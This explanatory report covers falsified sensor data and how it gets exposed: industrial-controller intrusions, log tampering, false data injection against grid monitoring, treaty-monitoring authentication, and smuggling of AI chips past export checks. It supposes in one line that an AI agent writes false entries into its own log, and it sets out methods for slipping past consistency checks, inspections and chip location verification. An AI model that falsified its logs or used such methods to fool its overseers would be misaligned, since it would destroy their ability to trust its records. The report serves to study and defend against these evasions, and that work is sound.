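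*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning from the FBI, CISA, NSA and four other US government bodies, describes intrusions since at least March 2026 into industrial controllers connected directly to the internet. The victims included water and energy organizations and local governments. The intruders changed the data on operators' displays. They also altered the controllers' programs in ways that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being alerted.

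The FBI found that intruders at one organization had kept the part of the program that did the ordinary work but overridden the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. The process would presumably have looked normal to anyone watching its output. A disabled alarm also gives a false reading, because operators take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

The warning, last updated on 22 July 2026, says that a few of the intrusions disrupted operations and cost money. It does not name the victims or describe the false values on their screens, so it is unclear whether the values were plausible enough to avoid alerting the operators. The agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran, with which the United States was in conflict, but they have published only part of their evidence.

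Much of their advice is about keeping controllers off the open internet. For one manufacturer's devices, they also tell operators to set a physical switch on the controller, which a remote intruder cannot move, to its "run" position.

### What happens to logs in ordinary break-ins

Few intruders need anything as elaborate as Stuxnet. On an office network, defenders mostly watch logs of who signed in, which programs ran and which files left the network. An intruder with administrator access can often delete or alter those logs, or switch off the software that writes them.

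Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives figures from the break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated during 2025.

| What intruders did | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Deleted files | 15.5% |
| Disabled or altered security tools | 10.2% |
| Cleared Windows event logs | 4.6% |
| Switched off Windows event logging | 4.4% |
| Changed the time stamps on files | 3.2% |
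| Cleared Linux or Mac system logs | 0.5% |

One intruder may do several of these things, so adding the rows could count the same case more than once. Investigators found that intruders had cleared or switched off the main Windows logs in between 4.6 and 9 percent of cases. The true share may be higher, because these figures include only tampering that investigators could still detect.

Logs go missing much more often than that. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Logs were missing in somewhere between 29 and 59 percent of cases, the figures for the problems ranked just below and above missing logs in the report's list. The main reason was that the logs were unavailable. Cases in which the organization had not kept them long enough doubled in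 a year, largely because some firewalls store only seven days of records by default, and a few only 24 hours.

Help Net Security's *Telemetry gaps leave networks vulnerable as attackers move faster* reports older Sophos findings that logs were missing in nearly 42 percent of cases and that criminals had disabled or wiped them in 82 percent of those, or about a third of all cases. In its newer findings, Sophos places more emphasis on logs that nobody collected or kept, so an investigator who finds a gap should not assume that an intruder made it.

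### How long intruders stay, and who notices

In Mandiant's 2025 cases the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The time depended on who noticed first:

| Who first told the victim | Share of cases | Median days undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 9 |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 |
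| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 |

Nearly half the victims therefore learned of the break-in from someone else. This is still much better than in 2011, when outsiders discovered 94 percent of cases and the median time to discovery was 416 days. Sophos reports a median of three days, but its customers are smaller, and more than two thirds of its cases came from organizations that already paid it to monitor their networks.

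Some groups of intruders stayed much longer than the overall median. Spies stayed for a median of 122 days, as did North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under their government's scheme to earn wages abroad. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), adds that intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while organizations commonly delete their logs after 90. In more than half of the espionage cases, a 90-day log would no longer have contained the break-in by the time someone discovered it, even if the intruder had deleted nothing.

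### Records that the watched machine cannot change

The standard protection against tampering is to send each log entry to a separate machine as soon as it is written. The watched computer can add entries there but is not permitted to change or delete them. An intruder who later wipes the computer destroys only the local copy. Similarly, when officials in Xi'an deleted surveillance video, their station had already sent its readings to Beijing.

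The store can also be tamper-evident. A common method gives each entry a short code, calculated from the entry's own text and the code before it:

code *n* = H(entry *n*, code *n* − 1)

The result of the function H almost certainly changes if even one letter of its input does. Editing entry 500 therefore changes code 500 and every later code. An administrator who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest code. If the recalculated chain no longer produces that code, someone has changed the record.

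The shorter, executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alert when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. That way, if an intruder switches off logging, defenders know they have lost sight of the machine. The store also needs its own administrators and passwords. Mandiant has seen ransomware gangs use stolen administrative access to destroy backups, and a log store that accepts the same passwords would be just as exposed.

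### What a separate log does not protect against

A separate store preserves whatever it receives, whether true or false. During the first Stuxnet attack, the controllers would have repeatedly sent such a store the same 21 seconds of old pressure readings. Each entry would have arrived promptly, in the right order and with a valid code, so the store would have kept an intact record of false readings. It would also preserve any false entries from a program that writes its own log, including an AI agent.

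The protection depends on when the intruder gained control. Entries sent before then are safe, so the first signs of the break-in often survive, but later entries come from a machine the intruder controls and may be false. An investigator who can date the takeover knows which entries to trust, but can't date it if the intruder left no trace of it.

A separate log store also cannot contain events that nobody recorded. Intruders increasingly hide in routers and other network equipment, which often has little storage and cannot run ordinary security software. An alert that triggers when logs stop arriving does not help if a device never sent any, or if a computer sends 10,000 entries an hour and leaves out three.

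Mandiant describes one group that copied whole virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and searched the copies while they were switched off. The copies held passwords and other secrets, but their security software was not running. The original machines had nothing to log because the group searched only the copies. Only the system that made the copies could have recorded the theft.

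A log entry can also be accurate but misleading. Sophos traced 67 percent of its cases to compromised identities, such as stolen or guessed passwords. When an intruder signs in with an employee's password, the log correctly records that the employee's account was used at that time. To learn that someone else used it, a defender needs evidence from outside the log, such as the employee's statement that he was asleep.

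## What exposes false data, and how much independent evidence is enough?

Thirteen cases of falsified data compare as follows.

| Case | Where the false data entered | Who controlled the sensor | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper, 2025 | Ship's own broadcast | Ship's operators | Satellite images | About 4 days, then about 42 |
| Ginza, 2023 | Ship's own broadcast | Ship's operators | A distant antenna, then satellite images | Over 6 weeks |
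| Pirop, 2026 | Ship's own broadcast | Ship's operators | One identity in two places | Not published |
| False warship tracks, 2020–21 | Networks of shore stations | Station operators | A shared trace in the data, then satellite images | About 11 months |
| Red Sea interference, 2025 | Radio signals reaching the receivers | Ships' owners | Impossible jumps by many ships | At least 4 months |
| Chang'an air station, 2016 | Air entering the samplers | Environment ministry | An audit and the neighbouring stations | About a month |
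| Songting steel mill, 2020–21 | Gas tubes to the monitors | The mill and its contractor | A visit by inspectors | At least 3 months |
| Volkswagen, 2008–15 | The car's behaviour in the test | Regulators | Road tests | About 7 years |
| Methbot, 2014–16 | Browser data and address records | The fraudster | Not published | Just over 2 years |
| ABN AMRO accounts | Pictures sent to the bank | The applicant | A man's face with a woman's document | Months |
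| Murcia face swap, 2026 | Video sent to the examiner | The suspect | A software fault | Not published |
| Wooden rocket launchers, 2022 | The scene below the drone | Russian forces | Ukrainian officials' disclosure | At least a few weeks |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Between the sensors and the plant's software | The plant, until intruders took over its controllers | An antivirus company's discovery | 2 to almost 5 years |

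Evidence from sensors the deceiver did not control settled several of these cases. Satellites photographed empty sea where the Skipper and the Ginza had reported their positions, and portable analysers measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars on the road. Other cases came to light because the data were physically implausible. A ship cannot jump hundreds of miles, and smog does not clear at one station while it thickens all around it. Both identity frauds ended because of a mistake. At Songting, inspectors saw that the mill was running.

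Insiders exposed few of the cases in the table. Ukrainian officials revealed their own decoys, but the contractor's employees who discovered the tampering at Songting took money to keep quiet.

Often an odd reading first raised suspicion, and evidence from elsewhere then confirmed that the data was false. How much false data an overseer can detect just by comparing readings with each other depends partly on mathematics, much of which engineers who study power grids have worked out.

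### Errors that pass a consistency check

A grid's control room collects more meter readings than it strictly needs, so that its software can check them against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual check. In a simplified model of the grid,

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of quantities the control room operators want to know, and e is the meters' random errors. H is a table of numbers that converts any state of the network into the readings it should produce. Those numbers depend on how the power lines connect and on their electrical properties.

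The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the meter readings, z. It calculates the readings that this estimate implies, Hx̂, and subtracts them from the actual readings. The difference, z − Hx̂, is called the residual. If the residual's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept.

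Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker would like to introduce. The new readings are the ones the grid would produce if its state really had changed by c. The estimate therefore moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have, however large an error the attacker introduces.

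In the smallest useful example, three sensors measure one quantity, whose true value is 10. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 16 | 12 | −2, −2, 4 | 4.9 |
| 10, 16, 16 | 14 | −4, 2, 2 | 4.9 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the attacker raises one sensor's reading by 6, the test detects the change and the false reading has the largest residual, but the test misses a change of 6 to all three sensors because they then give the same wrong number.

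Raising the readings of two sensors sets off the alarm but misleads whoever responds to it, because the only correct sensor now has the largest residual. A traditional remedy, described by Liu and colleagues, is to remove the reading with the largest residual and test again. Here that would discard the correct reading and leave two false ones that agree perfectly. *Optimal Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) develops this into an attack method. The attacker corrupts more than half of the readings that a false state would change, and the software rejects the remaining correct ones as bad data.

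Liu and colleagues stress that their attack is demanding, because the attacker must know H, which is hard to obtain, and must alter the right meters before the software uses their readings. But in simulations of a test network with 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases give one chosen quantity a chosen false value by altering only 10 meters.

Later research suggests that attackers need less inside knowledge, and gives less reason to hope that a more realistic model would help. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) studies attackers who infer the system's parameters from intercepted readings. It also notes that the test detects an added error of the form Hc only by chance, no more often than it raises false alarms. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) construct false readings that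 fit the more accurate nonlinear equations for alternating current. They conclude that grids need defences other than consistency tests.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from attacks on working grids. But an attacker who can replay every sensor at once does not need to know H, because the old readings were consistent with physics when the sensors took them. Comparing the replayed pressures at Natanz with each other at a single moment would therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

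### How many corrupted sensors are too many

Detecting that some sensor is wrong takes less evidence than finding out which one. In *On Redundant Observability*, Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove that a test can detect any falsification of up to q sensors if and only if the remaining sensors still determine the system's state, whichever q are removed. When p sensors all measure the same quantity, any one of them is enough to determine it, so a test can detect falsification unless the attacker controls all p.

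An overseer needs a majority of sound sensors to identify the corrupted ones. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that an overseer can correct for corrupted sensors only if they make up less than half of the total.

Suppose four sensors measure the same quantity and read 10, 10, 16 and 16. The true value could be 10, with two sensors raised, or 16, with two lowered. Both explanations require two corrupted sensors, so the overseer can't tell from the readings which is right. In general, if an attacker may have corrupted q sensors, the overseer can recover the true state only if any two possible states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors.

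| Sensors of the same quantity | Most corrupted sensors a test can detect | Most corrupted sensors an overseer can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

A second sensor can therefore reveal a problem but not show which sensor is wrong, and four sensors can identify no more false ones than three can. Collecting readings over time can help when the sensors measure different parts of a changing system, but Fawzi and colleagues show that it cannot raise the limit above half of the sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still treats this as the limit. It adds that checking whether a particular system reaches the limit can take an enormous amount of computation, because the number of sensor combinations grows quickly as sensors are added.

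Real sensors are never exact, so a test has to tolerate small differences, and a careful falsifier can stay within that tolerance. Lee and colleagues limit the damage here too. For p sensors of one quantity, each accurate to within v, their formula gives a largest undetected error in the estimate of

(√p + 1) × v

provided at least one sensor is sound. With three thermometers accurate to half a degree, that is about 1.4 degrees. If the attacker controls all three, there is no limit.

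The rule about majorities applies when an overseer does not know which sensors are sound. One sensor that the attacker certainly could not reach can outweigh any number of others. A majority vote among the Ginza's thousands of false positions would have placed it in the western Black Sea, but a few satellite images showed that it was elsewhere. This is why a single outside source exposed the false data in so many of the cases, while counting readings rarely did.

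### Sensors that fail together

In the theorems, the number of sensors means the number that an attacker has to corrupt separately. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each of three sensors, and the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting at least two, enough to outvote the third, is about 0.7 percent. If the same password opens all three, the chance is 5 percent, the same as with one sensor. Three sensors with one owner, one maintenance contractor or one software flaw should therefore count as one.

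Shared dependencies among sensors are easy to overlook. At Natanz, the operators' screens and the automatic protection system used the same stream of readings. The ships off Port Sudan had different owners but relied on the same satellite signals.

Even a very large network can depend on one component. The worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests connects 321 monitoring stations, according to Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, so it is hard to deceive by tampering with just one. But an early security review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), identified the international data centre that receives the stations' data as a potential single point of failure, since someone could alter the data there without visiting any station. Draelos, the review's author, recommended, among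 other safeguards, that stations keep their own data for a short time. An investigator could then compare what a station had sent with what the centre had stored.

### False alarms when falsification is rare

Suppose a coast guard's software checks 100,000 ship-days (one ship's track for one day), and 100 of them contain false positions. The software flags 95 percent of the false tracks and 1 percent of the genuine ones. That gives 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one in eleven alerts is true.

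The software may still be useful, since it has reduced 100,000 tracks to about a thousand without losing many false ones.

A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal, provided its mistakes had nothing to do with those of the first. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alerts but only 10 of the 999 false ones, so nine out of ten confirmed alerts would be real. Each independent check of this quality multiplies the odds by 95, because it flags false tracks 95 times as often as genuine ones:

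odds of falsification after k checks = (100 ÷ 99,900) × 95ᵏ

The odds that a ship-day's data are false are about 1 to 10 after it fails one check, 9 to 1 after two and nearly 860 to 1 after three. But requiring all three failures would miss 14 of the 100 false ship-days.

A second check adds very little if it goes wrong for the same reason as the first. If two ships use one identity number, the resulting track could fail both a speed test and a distance test, and an analyst who counted these failures as two independent pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident. A satellite radar image would be a better second check because a duplicated number does not affect radar.

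Real ship tracks are messy, so detection rules need to be strict. In the data behind *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 36.1 percent of vessels had at least one reported position more than 5 kilometres from the predicted one, so a rule that flagged every such ship would have been useless. The team instead required at least 70 percent of the positions in a half-hour window to be anomalous, a threshold that fewer than 10 percent of windows exceeded.

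The right balance also depends on what follows an alert. Ordering a satellite image after a false alarm wastes some money, while accusing another government of breaking a treaty could do lasting harm. Missed cases also have political consequences. Van der Vink and Paine write that during American and Soviet negotiations over nuclear testing limits between 1982 and 1990, opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw of seismic verification.

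SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded in a study of arms control that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, so negotiators have to decide for each agreement. According to the study, verification is meant to deter violations through the threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. A check can deter cheating without catching everyone, as long as getting caught is likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk.

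### Trusting a sensor on the other side's territory

Sometimes the best place for a sensor is on land that the suspected party controls. In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on seismic stations that would have checked Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* how Sandia tried to make the stations' data trustworthy to both sides.

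The United States had to be sure that the Soviets could not forge the data. The Soviets insisted on reading everything the station sent, because the Americans could otherwise have used it to transmit other information. Encrypting the messages would have satisfied the Americans but not the Soviets.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings openly, followed by a short code calculated from the whole message with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once. They would receive the key later and could then check that the code contained nothing hidden. Until then they had to trust the code, though changing the key often could shorten the wait to little more than a signal's round trip by satellite.

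Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, removed the wait. It uses two different keys, and knowing one does not reveal the other. The station would encrypt each message with a key that only the Americans had. The Soviets would hold the matching key, which would let them read messages but not create them. Tampering with the equipment in the borehole would destroy the secret key.

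Each message would also contain agreed details such as the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The Americans would accept a message only if these details appeared correctly after decryption. A forger without the key would have to guess. Simmons gives an example with 63 agreed bits, where a random guess has a 1 in 2⁶³ chance of passing, or about one in nine billion billion. The time and message number would also expose an old message sent again, because they would not match the expected values.

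If the Americans detected a test, they could still have trouble convincing other countries. They had the secret key, so the Soviets could accuse them of forging the evidence, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Sandia's answer was to put several separate encryption devices in a chain. Each side and at least one third party would build one device and keep its key secret. A forger would then need every key, so the Soviets could not discredit the data by publishing their own.

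*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons's later account of the same work, concludes that "a complete technical solution is in hand". That conclusion holds only for a narrower problem than the title suggests, because the paper assumes that a suitable system for collecting the data exists and considers only what someone might do to the data afterwards, such as forging, altering or resending it.

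A valid signature proves where a reading came from and that nobody has changed it since, but the reading can still be false, as with the chilled freezer probe. Even the proof of origin depends on the signing key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses AI chips that would sign reports of their own location, and warns that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

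### Seals, cameras and seismometers

Nuclear inspectors cannot stand beside every container of uranium, so they use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A tamper-evident seal shows the next inspector that someone has opened a container, though it does not stop them from opening it. A camera may record who it was. If the camera digitally signs each picture when taking it, the plant's staff cannot substitute another picture without the inspector noticing, but they can still change what happens in front of the lens.

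The stations that monitor for nuclear tests combine these ideas. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes equipment in locked vaults with switches that detect intrusion. Seismic stations send the state of the switch in the same stream as their readings. The stations sign their data, and the data centre excludes anything with an invalid signature when it looks for explosions. A saboteur could therefore make the centre stop using a station's data by corrupting its signatures, but the centre would know it had lost the station.

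The stations also require authentication for commands, including calibration commands. Otherwise an intruder could make a working instrument give wrong readings without tampering with the data it sends.

Sandia describes these protections as one of two factors. The other is geophysical analysis, in which analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Each factor can catch tampering that the other misses. A signature does not reveal that someone has disturbed the ground around a seismometer, but a comparison with other stations might. A well-made forgery that fitted the other stations' data might pass that comparison, but the forger would not have the key needed to sign it.

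The network has a good record against at least one uncooperative country. Heinonen notes in *Seismology improves situational awareness* that a station in Finland clearly recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea had no access to the station and could not stop the seismic waves from reaching it. The recordings came from distant sensors, so they are not evidence that seals or cameras work as well. North Korea announced the tests itself, so the recordings did not expose a secret, but they do show that explosions of that size would have been very hard to hide.

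Detection is less certain for smaller explosions. According to Heinonen, the network can detect seismic events above magnitude 4 anywhere in the world. A weaker one might escape notice if it happened far from any station.

Seals and other physical safeguards also vary in quality. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written by specialists who test such devices for weaknesses, reports that they often find "security theatre", or measures that look more secure than they are, including in international nuclear safeguards. The paper adds that such measures are not always bad, since the appearance of security may discourage an attack for a while. But a seal that a skilled person can open and restore is worse than a missing seal in one respect, because the inspector will take it as proof that nobody opened the container.

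Inspectors also need to know that no one has altered or replaced the equipment they left behind. Berkeley Lab has developed a way to look for tampering with arms-control monitors in foreign countries using differential fuzz testing, in which a tester gives many unusual inputs to two devices that should be identical and looks for differences in their responses. An altered device may behave normally in ordinary use but respond differently to an input that the person who altered it did not anticipate.

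### Deceptions that nobody caught

The table lists only deceptions that someone exposed or disclosed, so it cannot show how often deception succeeds. Thirteen exposed cases might come from 14 deceptions, nearly all of which failed, or from 1,300, of which 99 percent succeeded.

The selection of cases also distorts which methods seem to work. Anyone can compare a tanker's reported position with public satellite images, but outsiders cannot examine the selfies that a bank receives. Ships probably make up five of the thirteen cases more because outsiders can check them than because people at sea are unusually dishonest. Armies have good reason to keep a working decoy secret, so the public may hear of one only when the army decides that publicizing it is more useful than keeping it secret.

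The durations of known deceptions are biased in two directions. A deception that lasts for years gives investigators more chances to notice it than one that lasts an afternoon, so long deceptions are over-represented among known cases. But the longest deceptions may be missing because they are still running and nobody has exposed them.

Researchers can partly avoid this bias by examining a whole population instead of only known cases. Greenstone and colleagues examined Chinese cities whether or not anyone suspected them of falsifying data, and Raymaker's team examined ships worldwide. Both methods still miss some falsification, such as errors that are small or stay the same throughout the period studied.

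Random inspections can give a more direct estimate. Suppose inspectors choose 300 factories at random, arrive unannounced with their own instruments and find no false data. If 1 percent of all factories were falsifying, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Inspections aimed at suspicious factories will usually catch more falsifiers per visit, but this calculation doesn't apply to them, because the chosen factories are not typical. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors would recognize every falsification. If they would miss half, the same 300 clean visits show only that the rate is probably below 2 percent.

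## How have controls on AI chips and AI services been deceived?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. But once a chip is abroad, officials mostly rely on documents from the buyer and seller to know where it is. Either can falsify them, much as a tanker's crew can falsify the ship's position.

Governments try to control chips because the other ingredients of advanced AI are harder to control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. A few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the chip supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has limited access to the most powerful chips since 2022. But C4ADS (2026), a non-profit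 that investigates illicit trade, finds that restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading designer, still reach China, partly through university purchases and partly through Southeast Asia.

### Paperwork, audits and visits

An auditor can check that an exporter's paperwork is consistent, including the licence, the invoice, the buyer's statement of what the chips are for, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of receipt. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the effectiveness of this check as low, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They expect it to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

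Chips also become harder to trace as they are resold. Many customers buy Nvidia's chips inside servers from companies such as Super Micro or Dell, or from distributors that supply many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it plans to divert them, but they may not ignore warning signs. Front companies can deceive a manufacturer too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors.

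Sellers therefore audit some of their customers, and BIS inspects some sites itself, but the bureau is short of staff for these visits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says its resources are so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory.

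### Thousands of dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with deceiving both kinds of visitor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user. A logistics firm then repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

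The manufacturer was Super Micro, and one of the accused, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was its co-founder, a board member and a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men and the buyer's executives gave Super Micro's compliance team false documents about where the servers would end up. If so, the compliance team relied on an account that one of the company's own leaders had helped falsify.

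The indictment alleges that the defendants also prepared for on-site checks by setting out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, at the places where the buyer supposedly kept its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were later reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add, citing the indictment, that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

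Surveillance cameras recorded the two brokers at work, and the Justice Department has published stills from the footage. The department does not say who owned the cameras, what first alerted investigators, or whether the replicas fooled anyone.

Like the wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine, the replicas copied only what the other side was likely to examine: a casing, a box and a serial number. A serial-number sticker does not prove that the equipment under it is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and check the credentials of the people who meet them against a list submitted in advance. A stronger test, which no replica could pass, is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.

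The Justice Department's statement alleges thousands of dummies, but an FBI official quoted in it refers to "hundreds of servers" diverted. In another smuggling case, Super Micro apparently charged about $266,000 a server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,900 servers, though newer models may cost much more.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, writes that he admitted four counts and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have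 not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive, working on behalf of the company Megaspeed, had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes the charges as an expansion of the Super Micro case.

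### A sale that the sellers stopped

Ordinary suspicion can work when nobody at the seller is helping the buyer. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a $61.8 million order for 232 servers that an American company placed for a customer in Thailand. Prosecutors allege the servers were really meant for China.

In January 2024 the server manufacturer, which CRN believes to be Super Micro, noticed that emails about the Thai customer's purchase included a company based in China but not the customer. Staff at the chip designer, apparently Nvidia, also had doubts. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. In April one of the accused tried again, requesting 500 chips for a different Thai company and supplying a certificate that named that company as the final user.

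Around the time of the first order, BIS received an anonymous email with screenshots of the would-be buyers' correspondence. Two years later, border officers at Newark airport searched one defendant's phone and found a group chat in which another defendant had told his partners not to mention China. These are also charges that have not been tested at trial.

Nvidia told CRN that the case showed that its checks were working well. The checks did work here, but the buyers had made an obvious mistake in their emails. In the dummy-server case, servers worth forty times as much went through.

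OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relays an August 2025 report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments already under investigation. The report relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. A tracker provides independent evidence of the chips' location only while it stays with them. A tracker in the packaging would have stayed behind when the logistics firm put the servers in new boxes.

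### Measuring distance by response time

A chip could report its own position, but its owner could falsify that report or feed the chip false GPS signals. A response-time check avoids both problems by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a query.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server verifies the signature and measures the time between question and answer. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so

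greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the regulator suspects that the chip is in Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

| Round-trip time | Chip is within | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | No |
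| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |

Indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own computing time all slow the answer, which makes the circle larger than it needs to be. An owner can also add delay on purpose, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a distant chip never falls inside a small circle. With several servers, the regulator can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

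Slow answers are therefore ambiguous. O'Gara and colleagues suggest treating a chip as suspect whenever the measurements cannot rule out a forbidden location. That removes the benefit of adding delay, but it also puts honest owners with poor connections under suspicion. A server close to the approved site helps these owners because the answer crosses less of the network and is delayed less.

Some versions of the check give up part of this protection to get a more precise estimate. Suppose a regulator assumes that signals on ordinary internet routes make only 100 kilometres of progress per millisecond. A 9-millisecond answer then suggests a distance of 450 kilometres. But a chip 900 kilometres away could answer just as fast over a direct private fibre. O'Gara and colleagues, and Avellar and Grunewald, count such fast connections among the ways to defeat the check. They work against an estimate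 based on typical speeds, whereas the limit set by the speed of light still holds. (Strictly, that limit is 300 kilometres per millisecond, because radio signals through air or space travel faster than light in glass. The cautious circle for 10 milliseconds has a radius of 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen.)

### The secret key and the trusted servers

The signature is meant to prevent another computer from answering for the chip. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer near the Singapore server to reply within a millisecond or two, but that computer could not sign the random number. It would have to forward the number to the real chip in Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the answer, and the delay would reveal the chip's distance from the server.

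All this assumes that nobody can get the key out of the chip, but the owner has the chip and can spend as long as he likes trying. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who could read the key might load it onto another chip at the approved site. That chip would answer promptly with a valid signature while the original was being used in China.

The regulator must also be able to trust the servers. Someone who tampered with a server's clock could make every chip appear closer, and knocking a server offline would leave the regulator with fewer circles. O'Gara and colleagues recommend many well-protected servers and repeated measurements, and cite one protocol that still works when attackers control a certain share of the servers.

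Engineers have built a basic prototype of location verification for Nvidia's H100 chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, The Standard). Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for developing the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for running the servers. The upper annual figure is half a percent of what the buyer in the dummy-server case spent.

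### Chips that do not answer

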